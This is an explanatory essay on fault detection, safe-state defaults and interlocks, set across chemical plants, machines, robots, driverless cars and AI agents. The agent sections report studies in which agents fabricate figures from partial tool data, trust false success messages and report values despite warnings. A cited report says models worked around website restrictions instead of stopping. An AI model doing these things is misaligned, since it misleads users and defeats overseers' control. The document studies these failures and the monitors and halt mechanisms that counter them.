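On 3 March 2005, about 0.6 tonnes of hydrogen chloride escaped from the furnaces of a French chemical plant over ten minutes, and a neighbour reported the cloud. Two instruments measured the gas pressure at the furnace outlet, and one of them was badly calibrated. Its false reading made the control system close the valve the gas normally left through, so the gas came out of the furnaces and vents instead. The French Ministry of Ecology notes that the pressure reading had no alarm and that the plant had no way to compare the two instruments.

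Afterwards the plant installed an alarm on the difference between the two readings. For this kind of alarm, engineers measure how far the instruments normally differ, choose a tolerance somewhat above that, and set the alarm to go off if the difference exceeds the tolerance for more than a few seconds. The alarm works without a known correct pressure, so it can catch a drifting sensor whose reading stays within range and changes slowly.

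If two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the system can't determine which, so it has to act on the more cautious reading or call for help. With three, it can use the middle value, which stays reliable when only one sensor is faulty. Comparison fails when the sensors go wrong together, as when dirt fouled two level sensors in the same cooling-water basin at a French plastics plant. It also requires a fixed response to disagreement. At the plant that released zirconium tetrachloride, the pressure alarms contradicted the scale, and staff chose to believe the scale.

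### Checking that a command took effect

Controllers also use sensors to check what actuators have done. On 14 February 2007, a French chemical plant was restarting a furnace after maintenance to remove coke deposits. One of two valves had to close, but the coupling between its electric motor and its rod had broken, so the motor turned but the valve stayed open. The valve's position sensor counted the motor's turns instead of measuring the rod's position, so neither the controller nor the staff detected that the valve was open, and six tonnes of hydrocarbon gas escaped.

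Engineers call the remedy read-back: after a command, the system measures the result. The measurement can come from several points along the chain, and each later point rules out more failures:

| Evidence that the valve has closed | Failure that can still go unseen |
|---|---|
| The controller sent the command | The motor did not start |
| The motor turned | The coupling broke |
| The rod reached its closed position | The valve leaks although it is shut |
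| The flow downstream stopped | The flow meter is faulty |

On 15 January 2009, another valve failed to separate a petrol pipeline from a heating oil pipeline. Somebody had not closed it properly, but the control room received a signal that it was shut. The refinery delivered 4,900 cubic metres of heating oil containing 17% petrol, and more than half of it reached 2,070 customers. The mixture could give off ignitable vapour at 22 °C instead of 55 °C, and two people suffered slight burns in a small explosion at a fuel retailer. Testing the oil on arrival would probably have exposed the mixture, whatever the valve's position signal showed.

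### Diagnostic coverage

Engineers measure how good such checks are by their diagnostic coverage, the detected share of dangerous failures:

diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures ÷ rate of all dangerous failures

Suppose valves like the one at the furnace suffer ten dangerous failures per million hours. In five, the motor doesn't start; in three, the rod seizes and stalls the motor; and in two, the coupling breaks. A sensor that counts the motor's turns detects the first two kinds of failure, which account for eight of the ten, so its coverage is 80%. A sensor on the rod detects all ten, so its coverage is 100%.

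Now suppose an engineer remembers that these valves can also leak when fully shut, which happens twice per million hours. The rod sensor can't detect those leaks, so it catches only ten failures out of twelve, and its coverage falls to 83% although the valve hasn't changed. The coverage figure therefore depends on how complete the list of failures is. Under ISO 13849-1, coverage below 60% earns no credit, and coverage of 99% or more counts as high.

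### How often agents notice a quiet fault

Researchers can measure something similar for AI agents by making tools fail on purpose. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) used 24 multi-step tasks from a public benchmark, set in simulated environments such as a file system, a trading interface and travel booking. A program between the agent and its tools introduced one fault per trial. Three kinds of fault were loud: a timeout, a missing tool, and a call rejected because a parameter had been renamed. In the quiet fault, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent or a list missing an item.

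The agents ran on three pairs of models from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. Each pair had a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and a related model that does not. The analysis excluded 226 of the 1,920 trials because the fault was never triggered. Another language model, which was not told whether a fault had occurred, read each tool call, its result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgment matched a human's in 86% of a sample of 92 trials.

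| | Trials | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Loud fault | 936 | 91.3% |
| Quiet fault | 374 | 58.8% |
| No fault | 306 | 26.8% |

The last row matters because some agents report problems when nothing is wrong. If they would have done this equally often in the faulty trials, the quiet fault itself accounts for a report in about 44% of the trials that would otherwise have had none (32.0 ÷ 73.2). The same calculation gives 88% for loud faults. Neither the raw nor the corrected figure for quiet faults is high enough to count as diagnostic coverage under ISO 13849-1. The comparison is loose, because the standard weights failures by how often they occur in use, while Kraishan chose which faults to inject. Some of the altered values probably contained no clue, and an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it.

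Agents noticed each of the three loud faults in 91% to 92% of trials, even though the faults called for different reactions. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error message than to the content of a result. The results from *AgentCheck* (2026), a tool for testing agents under faults, are consistent with this. Average scores across five agent configurations ranged from 8.6 to 10 out of 10 for each kind of fault in running a tool, but from 4.2 to 5.2 for each kind of fault in the data.

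Telling agents to check their results made no real difference in one test. Kraishan added one line to the instructions of the two Claude models, asking for a brief check after every tool call, and their detection of quiet faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%. This was only one wording on two models, so other instructions might still help. An earlier study by Sun and colleagues found that a short warning helped when models had to judge a single tool output, but an agent may find the same advice harder to follow in the middle of a long task.

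Noticing a fault was also only loosely connected with recovering from it. Agents ended in the same state as in a fault-free run in 60.4% of the quiet-fault trials. Two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time, so the quiet fault had hardly any measurable effect on the final state. But the fault changed only what the agent read, not the environment itself, so an agent could give the user a wrong figure and still count as recovered.

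### Answers built on partial data

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) measured how often agents gave wrong figures in their final answers. They built 30 tasks around real files, small databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault. Four agents, based on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, produced 2,100 runs under faulty conditions. A separate model compared each answer with the known truth and graded it as correct, an honest failure, or a fabrication, in which the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value.

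Overall, 45.6% of the runs ended with a correct answer, 37.1% in honest failure and 17.3% in fabrication. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of its runs and the smaller Llama model in 25.9%. The type of fault mattered more than the model:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
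| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one run, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because the tool had returned only half the rows. The 38.3% figure for partial data is probably too low, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it was triggered, for example when the result had only one row.

An agent that adds up half the rows is counted as fabricating, even though it calculated correctly from the data it received. Similarly, when the control system at the hydrogen chloride plant closed a valve, it acted correctly on the pressure reading it received, which was false. To test whether the content of the tool's result was responsible for fabrication, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the point of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result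 and 16.0% with an explicit refusal.

An instruction never to make up a value reduced the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but the rate with partial data rose from 38% to 40%. This fits Kraishan's result, since an agent that doesn't detect that its data are incomplete has no reason to apply the instruction.

The two studies seem to disagree about reasoning, but they made different comparisons. In Kraishan's trials, the reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their sibling models. The instructions told all the models to work step by step, so the siblings could still write out some reasoning. Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out any reasoning before each action, and fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. A little written reasoning may help an agent question a result, and longer deliberation may not help further.

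They also built a monitor in which a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, watches the agent once an error has appeared and can send it corrections. Before the agent submits its answer, code extracts the main values and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool result. The code also recalculates totals, averages and counts from the retrieved rows. Finally, the second model checks that the answer addresses the original question. After a rejection, the agent may revise its answer once.

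With the full monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. With only the code checks on the final answer, fabrication fell to 13.4%. When the tools returned partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1% with the full monitor, and was 40.7% with the code checks alone. The monitor intervened only after an error message, which partial data don't trigger. The code checks could compare the answer only with what the tools had returned, so they would pass a sum of half the rows.

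Better handling of error messages has the same limit, because a quiet fault produces no error message. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) sent the agent a new message that repeated the error and advised it to retry, change the call or stop. On one benchmark, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for small open models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks.

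### Stronger models

Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Llama models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger models might do better. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) and seven open models. Even stronger models have come out since.

The agents had to count how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions, using an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. In the faulty runs, the catalogue could fail to apply one of the conditions and return a count that was too high, with a normal success code. The open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs, Luna in 59.0%, Terra in 62.3% and Sol in 89.4%. Without a fault, Sol gave the correct count in 98.6% of runs, more often than Luna or Terra.

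Stronger models probably just reach the wrong number more reliably, and are not necessarily worse at noticing faults. The response contained only a number, so even a careful reading could not have exposed the fault. The result shows that a better model does not solve the problem by itself when the evidence is missing from its tool results.

Such faults occur outside the laboratory. Dip and colleagues sent plausible but slightly wrong requests to 15 public research databases, and 11 of them answered at least one request with a wrong result that looked normal. In the worst case, a database ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count 691 times too large.

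### False success messages

The counterpart of the furnace valve is a tool that reports success although nothing has changed. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, simulated this with airline reservations. The agent asked for a change, the tool replied that it had succeeded, and the reservation stayed as it was. The agent could discover this by opening the reservation again. How often it did so before relying on the change varied enormously:

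| Model | Runs | Saw the unchanged reservation in time | Saw it too late | Never saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 83% | 3% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 8% | 80% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 4% | 22% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Luna and Terra belong to the same family but behaved in nearly opposite ways, so a developer can't infer this habit from a model's maker or general ability. The agent relied on the false message in all 84 runs where it had not seen the unchanged reservation in time, and in 17 of the 57 runs where it had.

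The habit also depended on the software around the model. With four of the models, He and colleagues removed a cue that had prompted agents to look at the reservation again. The number of runs in which agents discovered the problem in time fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number in which they relied on the false success message rose from 76 to all 115. Plant engineers don't rely on such a cue; they program the controller to check the valve after every command. A developer can similarly have the software reopen the reservation after every change. This catches the false success message with any model, provided the software checks the stored record and not the tool's own report.

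### Which checks work on tool results

Range checks work on a tank because its level can't be below empty or above full. Some tool results have limits too. He and colleagues also altered round trips so that the return flight came before the outbound one. Both dates were in the same tool result, so one line of ordinary code would have caught the error, yet agents used the impossible return date in all 149 runs.

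Most tool results have no such limit. A catalogue search can correctly return 12 records or 12,000, and an email or news article has no range. The closest equivalent that Dip and colleagues tested was a set of rules learned from correct responses, such as which fields normally appear and how their values relate. These rules raised an alarm in 3.5% of runs with a faulty count and 6.2% of runs without a fault, so they were useless for detecting faulty counts.

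Comparison carries over to AI agents much better. Suppose a catalogue holds 120 liver samples, 70 of them from women. The software requests the samples from women, the samples not from women, and all the samples. The first two counts, 70 and 50, must add up to the third, 120. If the catalogue ignores the condition on sex, all three requests return 120, and the first two add up to 240 instead. As with the two pressure sensors, the check reveals an error even when the right answer is unknown. Dip and colleagues examined 84 documented operations in 13 public APIs and found that 61 allow an exact check of some kind. But these were databases with structured records, and no comparable sum exists for the text of a web page or a colleague's message.

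The three requests also go to the same catalogue, so they are less independent than two separate sensors. If the catalogue misreads a condition the same way every time, the check won't catch the error. When the researchers wrote six new types of fault, the check reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and all the remaining errors came from faults it could not detect. Querying a second database would be a stronger check, but often there isn't one.

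What happens after a failed check turned out to matter as much as the check itself. The researchers compared three responses by the harness, the program that runs the agent's tool calls:

| Wrong answers under quiet faults | Open models | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Harness warns the agent | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Harness warns and allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
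| Harness withholds the value | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Many agents received a correct warning and reported the number anyway, as the refinery's staff kept filling the tank after the alarm. Sol mostly heeded the warning, so a stronger model did help here, but its accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 98.6% to 77.8%. Withholding the number worked for every model and did not reduce average accuracy on fault-free tasks.

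Withholding the value means that users often get no answer. When it was withheld, the open models answered that the count could not be determined in 95.8% of the faulty runs, and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. If a quarter of all requests were faulty, the protected agents would answer 67% of all requests and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong, compared with 90% and 24.6% for unprotected agents.

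Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, report no undetected wrong answers for a system that verifies results and chooses a remedy for each type of failure. Their main benchmark used scripted tools and a fixed schedule of faults, and only a small additional test used a live model. A verifier can catch every wrong answer more easily when its designers know which faults to expect.

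Agents can catch some faults that no one listed in advance, which gives them one advantage over a plant controller. Kraishan gives examples of clues that a result is corrupted, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity or a stock symbol that belongs to a different company. An engineer would have to program a separate check for each. The agents had no such checks and still treated more than half of the corrupted results as a problem, but they also raised false alarms in about a quarter of the trials where nothing was wrong.

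## Safe-state defaults and the cases where stopping is dangerous

A system that has detected a fault still has to respond to it. In the experiments by Dip and colleagues, the software could withhold a doubtful count, and the worst result was a missing answer. Faults in industrial equipment can rarely be handled so easily, because a valve is in some position when the fault occurs, and liquid, gas or heat may keep arriving whatever the controller does. Designers therefore choose a safe state in advance and, where they can, build the equipment to enter that state on its own.

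### Valves that move by themselves

Suppose the petrol tank's shutoff valve has a strong spring that pushes it shut. Compressed air holds it open against the spring, and a small electric valve lets the air in while it receives current. If the current stops, the small valve releases the air and the spring closes the inlet. The inlet therefore closes if a cable is cut, an air hose bursts or the logic unit goes dead. Engineers call this arrangement de-energise-to-trip.

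It also covers causes the designers didn't list. They don't have to predict whether a flood or a rat will interrupt the current, because the inlet closes either way. Few other techniques in functional safety handle unanticipated faults so simply.

A valve's safe position depends on what the valve is for. BARPI says that a valve used to contain a leak should fail closed, while one used to drain a circuit should fail open. The choice is harder for a valve that supplies cooling water to a reactor. It should normally fail open to keep the reaction from overheating, but failing closed may be better if the contents react violently with water and the cooling coil might leak. BARPI traces five accidents to a wrong choice in setting up an actuator, such as whether to make it fail-safe. After one of them, the company changed the safe position.

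BARPI makes an exception for equipment whose trip could create a new danger or very large losses. A valve that releases firefighting water into a workshop is a likely example, since a spring that opened it at every power cut would soak the machines and might ruin them. Designers can let such a valve hold its position when the power supply fails, but they then have to monitor the supply and the circuit, raise an alarm if either fails, and have another measure ready.

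Control systems also need a safe default for when power returns. In a 1994 accident in BARPI's sample, two jobs were going on at once, and the controller had been wrongly programmed to open a valve when it reset. Ammonia escaped and injured three workers, one fatally.

A spring protects only against the loss of energy. It can't free a seized valve or correct a false signal that arrives while the power is on.

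### Three ways to stop a machine

For machines with moving parts, the main question is when the motors should lose power. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), the standard on the electrical equipment of machines, is better known by its number, IEC 60204-1. Its three stop categories differ on exactly this point, as summarised in Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*:

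| Stop category | Sequence | Motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | Without power |
| 1 | Stop the machine under power, then cut the power | Without power |
| 2 | Stop the machine under power | Power stays on |

A category 0 stop is uncontrolled because it cuts power to the motor, which then can't brake. Suppose a loaded conveyor runs at two metres a second and friction alone slows it by half a metre per second every second. It travels four metres before it stops. If the motor brakes the conveyor, as in a category 1 stop, and slows it eight times as quickly, it travels only half a metre. That is much better for a person with a sleeve caught in the belt.

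But a category 1 stop needs a working motor, drive and controller, and one of these may be the part that has failed. According to Schneider Electric, the power goes off once the machine has stopped, whereas wenglor's *Stop Category* describes a time-delayed disconnection. If a faulty drive speeds the conveyor up instead of braking it, a circuit that waits for standstill would never cut the power, but a one-second timer still would.

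In a category 2 stop, the motors hold the machine in position, which is useful when a robot arm pauses with a heavy part in its gripper. According to wenglor, this category may not be used for an emergency stop. The motors are still live, so a stray command can set the machine moving. The French workers at the etching bath faced a similar danger because their machine was only in standby. The company later required staff to switch the machine off at its main isolator before opening it.

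The 2016 edition also revised the requirements for "safe torque off", a function that stops a drive from producing any turning force in its motor. This prevents an unexpected start, but a hoist will drop its load unless a mechanical brake grips the shaft. No stop category is best for every machine, and Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* leaves the choice to the risk assessment and the machine's function.

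### Plants where the default did harm

On 1 August 1997, an electrical fault at a French ammonia plant produced a false signal that a compressor had stopped. The signal closed a valve on the outlet of a scrubber, a column that removes leftover gases from liquid ammonia. The scrubber filled up, and the local device that normally released the leftover gases let out liquid ammonia instead. This device had no alarm. A control-room operator noticed the smell, and staff closed a valve by hand and put up a water curtain, but the ammonia poisoned some workers outside.

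Closing the outlet may well have been the right response to a real compressor stop, but it was unsafe if the compressor was still running. The valve worked as its designers intended, so checking its position would have revealed nothing wrong, while measuring the level in the scrubber would have shown the problem. According to the French Ministry of Ecology, the plant later installed central level control with an alarm. It also replaced the relay that had passed on the false signal with a safety mechanism independent of the process controller.

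The second case happened at a French sewage works that produces biogas. At 1:15 in the morning on 23 March 2010, a bad end-of-travel connection on a valve disabled the program that set the route for the gas. The gas could no longer reach its users or the flare, which burns off any excess, but bacteria kept producing it. When the storage vessel was full, the gas escaped through a hydraulic safety valve. The operator couldn't do anything from the control room, so they went to the site and spent several minutes in breathing apparatus working on a stiff manual valve.

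About 600 kilograms of gas, mostly methane, escaped in 20 to 25 minutes, or 24 to 30 kilograms a minute. The harm from stopping the automation grew at this rate until someone arrived and opened the right valves. If the operator had needed two hours, the plant would have released about three tonnes. The safety valve kept the vessel from bursting, as intended, but the plant had no default route to the flare when its program stopped. The company changed the design to make it more reliable and replaced the stiff valves.

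In 1996, a fatal explosion occurred at a French fine-chemicals plant after a technician turned off the control box for a chute above a reactor. The reactor was producing a chlorinated compound from alcohol and thionyl chloride, a liquid that reacts with water to form two toxic gases. Staff had used the chute, which had two valves, to load powder for the previous product. When the technician turned off the control box, there was a noise, a protective disc on a glass column broke, and smoke appeared. The technician told a trainee to follow and left. The trainee did not leave immediately and died in the explosion or from the gases.

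Investigators found the chute's lower valve open and its two compressed-air hoses swapped. Air through one hose opens the valve and air through the other closes it, so the swap put the valve in the opposite position to the one its controller commanded. The favoured explanation is that water in the chute fell into the reactor. Laboratory tests showed that this could raise the pressure faster than the safety disc could relieve it. ARIA lists two other contributing factors: nobody had prepared the chute for the change of product, and the technician used the control box at the wrong moment.

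No choice of safe position would have helped, because the swapped hoses reversed every command. BARPI points out that the valve had no end-of-travel signal, so the controller couldn't detect the mismatch. The company installed screw connectors that fit only one way, and displays that take the valve positions from switches on the valves. The connectors are the more interesting remedy because they prevent the mistake rather than detect it.

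### Trips that cause damage

Even a trip that works as designed can be hazardous. While a polyethylene reactor at a French petrochemical plant was restarting, a mismatch in the reported position of a safety valve triggered an emergency sequence that emptied several tonnes of high-pressure ethylene into a cooling tower. During the discharge, another valve opened quickly to add water and steam, and metal rubbed against metal because a Teflon part was missing. Hot particles flew out with the gas and ignited it at the top of the stack. The flames were 100 metres high for a few seconds, but nobody was hurt.

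According to ARIA, the plant had emptied the reactor this way more than 40 times without a fire. That record does not show that the risk was negligible, because even if each discharge had a 7% chance of igniting, there would be about a one in twenty chance of 40 discharges without a fire. A disagreement about a valve's position triggered the trip, so each false alarm of this kind exposed the plant to the same small risk.

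A shutdown can cause damage if it happens too quickly, as it did in a phosgene leak on 14 May 2012. High pressure in a steam circuit triggered a shutdown, and the isolation valves closed so fast that they sent a pressure wave through the pipe, which broke a drain valve. Phosgene, a highly toxic gas, poured into the sealed enclosure around the unit. The enclosure and a second set of safety devices held, with homes 260 metres away. A slower valve would have caused a smaller pressure wave but let more through before it closed. Designers therefore have to specify both the safe state and how fast the equipment reaches it.

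Some safe states also take several steps to reach. In April 1992, a power supply card failed in the control system of a hydrogen peroxide plant. The emergency shutdown was only partly automatic, and staff did not carry out several manual steps. Nobody checked properly that the plant had reached its safe state. An explosion and fire destroyed a quarter of the 4,000-square-metre unit, and one person died. A partly automatic shutdown can be more dangerous than it looks, because staff may think the sequence has finished when it has only started.

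### Robots that fall without power

A conveyor stays in place when it loses power, but a standing two-legged robot falls over. ISO defines robots with "actively controlled stability" as those that need active control to remain balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power".

A falling robot is a serious hazard. If a rigid pole 1.75 metres long topples from upright, its top hits the floor at about seven metres a second, faster than an object dropped from the same height. A robot with bending joints falls differently, and its motors might soften the landing if they still work, but the estimate shows why a category 0 stop can injure the person it is meant to protect. A category 2 stop keeps the robot upright only while its battery, sensors and balancing program work.

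That leaves something like a category 1 stop, in which the robot lowers itself under power and then switches off. In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid designed to work close to people (*Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, Claims Journal, 2026). It drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner, according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026), so it has less far to fall.

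Kneeling takes time. If the robot needs half a second to recognise a person and two seconds to kneel, someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second covers four metres before it finishes. Someone coming round a warehouse corner may already be closer than that. The robot also needs working leg motors. A broken knee joint is a good reason to stop, but it may make kneeling impossible, so designers need a second posture for that case, and perhaps a third for a failing battery. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) makes the related point that a polished demonstration reveals little about rare and messy situations.

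No published ISO standard sets out what such a robot must do. When the proposal for ISO 25785-1 went to members, ISO had neither published nor begun developing a safety standard for balancing industrial robots. ISO 10218 covered industrial robots but not the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for driverless trucks excluded balancing machines. ISO listed the new standard as a working draft in June 2025 and has since listed it as a committee draft under consultation. A draft for a wider vote normally follows, and then publication.

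Even when finished, part 1 will cover only the robot itself, in workplaces closed to the public. Part 2 is to cover installing robots for particular jobs, and robots in homes fall outside the scope. Companies may not wait for the standards. Koetsier expects humanoids to work outside safety fences within 18 months and thinks the standards are nowhere near ready. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that standards lag behind the technology. Research is further along than the standards, as the review describes a trend towards control methods that cope with hardware failures and falls.

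### Cars that should have stayed put, and cars that should have moved

A driverless car is stable when it stops, but it may be in a traffic lane, where other drivers can run into it or it can block an ambulance. Engineers therefore speak of a "minimal risk condition", which may be an immediate stop, a stop at the kerb, or something else that suits the situation, and the car's software has to select one.

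On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' order suspending Cruise's permits, the car travelled about 20 feet (six metres) and reached seven miles an hour before it stopped again.

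According to Cruise's recall report to the federal road safety agency, the collision detection software had classified the impact as a hit from the side, and its response was to pull over out of traffic, as a considerate driver would after a minor bump on the door. The engineering firm Exponent, which analysed the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the car's cameras had briefly picked up the woman's legs but that the software did not classify or track her. It also found that the car stopped the second time because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault.

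So the car did eventually reach the right state, but for a reason unrelated to the person underneath. Its original stop was safe, and it lacked the information it needed to move again safely. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after such a collision. It estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might have recurred once every 10 to 100 million miles. A fleet driving a million miles a month would have one about every ten months to eight years, so road testing alone could easily have missed the problem.

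Waymo's cars had nearly the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed the cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo reported within days that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that they could go, and waited for the answer. So many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service.

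The cars read the lights correctly, then waited for remote staff to confirm what to do. This was a cautious default, and it would have caused only a short delay for one car at one broken light. But suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 30 arrive. After 15 minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait seven and a half minutes. A designer who tests the default on a single car won't find this backlog. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

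The Cruise and Waymo cases support different defaults. Making every Cruise car stay where it was after any fault would have avoided the dragging but blocked more roads. If Waymo removes too many requests for confirmation, a car could eventually cross a junction when it should have waited. A better rule would probably depend on what the car can establish. It would keep the car still after an impact until something has confirmed that nobody is near the wheels, and let it move at a traffic light that is out once the junction is clear.

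### A database migration interrupted halfway

Feng and colleagues treat the ability to recover as a separate part of safety in robots with learned control because physical actions are usually irreversible. They propose measuring it by injecting faults and recording how often the robot's fallback routine succeeds and how long it takes. A software agent that stops halfway through a job can leave data in a worse state than if the job had finished or never started, even though many of the agent's actions can be undone.

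Imagine an online shop with 800,000 past orders, each with an amount in euros. The developers want the amounts in cents, so an agent multiplies them by 100 overnight, in 80 batches of 10,000, while the shop stays open. During batch 48 the connection drops and the agent gets a timeout. A database normally carries out a batch completely or not at all, so either 470,000 or 480,000 amounts are now in cents, and the timeout doesn't show which. The number 1250 might mean €12.50 or €1,250.

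The agent has four options, and each goes wrong:

- **Halting** leaves the mixture in place. The shop's program still reads every amount as euros, so a customer who returns an item bought for €12.50 gets €1,250. If the shop makes 20 refunds an hour and nobody comes for five hours, about 60 of them will be wrong.
- **Rolling back** means dividing the converted amounts by 100. This works for the first 47 batches. If the agent also divides batch 48 and it had never taken effect, €12.50 becomes 12.5 cents. If the agent leaves it alone and it had taken effect, 10,000 amounts stay a hundred times too high.
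- **Finishing** means repeating batch 48 or skipping it. Repeating it may multiply the amounts twice, and skipping it may leave them in euros.
- **Handing over** gives a person the same puzzle in the middle of the night, and the wrong refunds continue while they read the log.

A more capable agent could work out what had happened by comparing batch 48 with a backup, but only if a backup existed and the agent thought to check it under pressure. As at the biogas plant, the underlying problem is that the system has no state partway through in which it can safely wait.

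The developers can create a safe state before the job starts. They add an empty column for cents and leave the euro column unchanged. The agent fills the new column with the euro amount times 100. This command is idempotent, meaning that running it twice gives the same result as running it once. The database saves each batch and its number in a single all-or-nothing step. The saved number is the checkpoint, which the agent can read after a dropped connection to find out whether batch 48 took effect.

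Meanwhile the shop's program writes every new or changed amount to both columns and keeps reading the euro column. When all the batches are done, a check confirms that the cents add up to 100 times the euros. The developers then change a setting so that the program reads the cents column, and they can change it back within seconds. Some weeks later they delete the euro column, which is the only step they can't reverse.

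The right default now depends on how far the job has got:

| Point of interruption | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| While filling the new column | Halt, then resume from the checkpoint | The shop still reads the euros, so waiting does no harm |
| After the program starts reading cents, if errors appear | Roll back by changing the setting | Both columns are up to date |
| After the deletion of the euro column | Go forward and repair | A restored backup would lack the newest orders |

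Handing over to a person is reasonable in the first two rows because the person has time. In the last row, restoring a nine-hour-old backup would lose 360 orders if the shop takes 40 an hour. A person should therefore approve the deletion beforehand rather than deal with its consequences.

Some effects lie outside the database. If the agent had also emailed each customer about the change, a rollback would not recall the emails, and repeating a batch would send them twice. The usual way to prevent duplicates is to attach a unique number to each message or payment, so that the receiving service ignores a second request with the same number. A wrong payment that has gone through needs a compensating action, such as a refund.

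Software has an equivalent of the spring. Some migrations lock a table while they run, and an agent that halts without releasing the lock blocks every order. The developers can make both the lock and the agent's password expire after, say, 60 seconds unless the agent renews them. An agent that loses contact for any reason then loses its lock and its access to the database, just as the tank's inlet closes when the current fails. But this is safe only if the database is left in a safe state. In the first version of the migration, an expired password would have produced the same mixture of euros and cents.

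Leaving the choice of default to the agent would be unwise, because it may not notice the fault or, as Liu and colleagues found, may carry on when it should hold back. The developers can write the table down and have the surrounding program apply it, but only if they know the steps in advance. An agent told only to "store the amounts in cents" may choose a method that never creates the second column, and then no table of defaults will fit. Preparation also takes storage, weeks of double entries and developers' time, so for a small job that anyone could redo by hand, halting and calling someone may be good enough.

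### Halting the agent from outside

Anthropic reported in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that when its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases they worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Relying on the model to stop itself is therefore a weak safe-state default, and laboratories also need a way to force it to stop.

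OpenAI described such a mechanism in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Engineers can design around this fixed upper limit, much as they do with a valve's closing time. The 35 seconds start with the order, so they don't include the time that people or monitors need to notice the problem.

An agent that issues a command every two seconds can issue 17 more in 35 seconds. If each batch of the shop's migration took five seconds, the agent would complete seven more batches in that time and convert another 70,000 amounts. These conversions would do no harm in the version with two columns. For the model, the halt resembles a category 0 stop, but a database server may go on executing a command it has already accepted. To stop the server's work too, the developers need a separate command that cancels it, and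 they have to know whether the database will undo or keep the partly finished work.

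## Interlocks and independent shutdown systems

An interlock works even if nobody has noticed a problem, whereas a halt order reaches an agent only after somebody has. A robot with an interlocked gate can't start while the gate is open, whatever its program commands. A high-level trip on a tank acts later, once the liquid has nearly reached the rim, but it also works without a human decision. In most of the accidents below, the protection would have worked if somebody had not switched it off, left out a part, or connected it to the same sensor as the normal controls.

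### A gate on a robot cell

OSHA lists interlocked barrier guards among the devices that keep workers away from a moving robot. Suppose an arm works inside a fence with a single gate. A typical interlock has four steps:

1. A switch senses whether the gate is shut. It has two separate contacts, so one stuck contact can't hide an open gate.
2. A safety relay, separate from the robot's controller, reads both contacts. If either one opens, the relay stops the robot and cuts the power to its motors.
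3. The motors stay without power as long as the gate is open. The robot's program can go on sending commands, but nothing moves.
4. Closing the gate does not restart the robot. Someone has to check that the cell is empty and then press a reset button, which is outside the fence and out of reach from inside.

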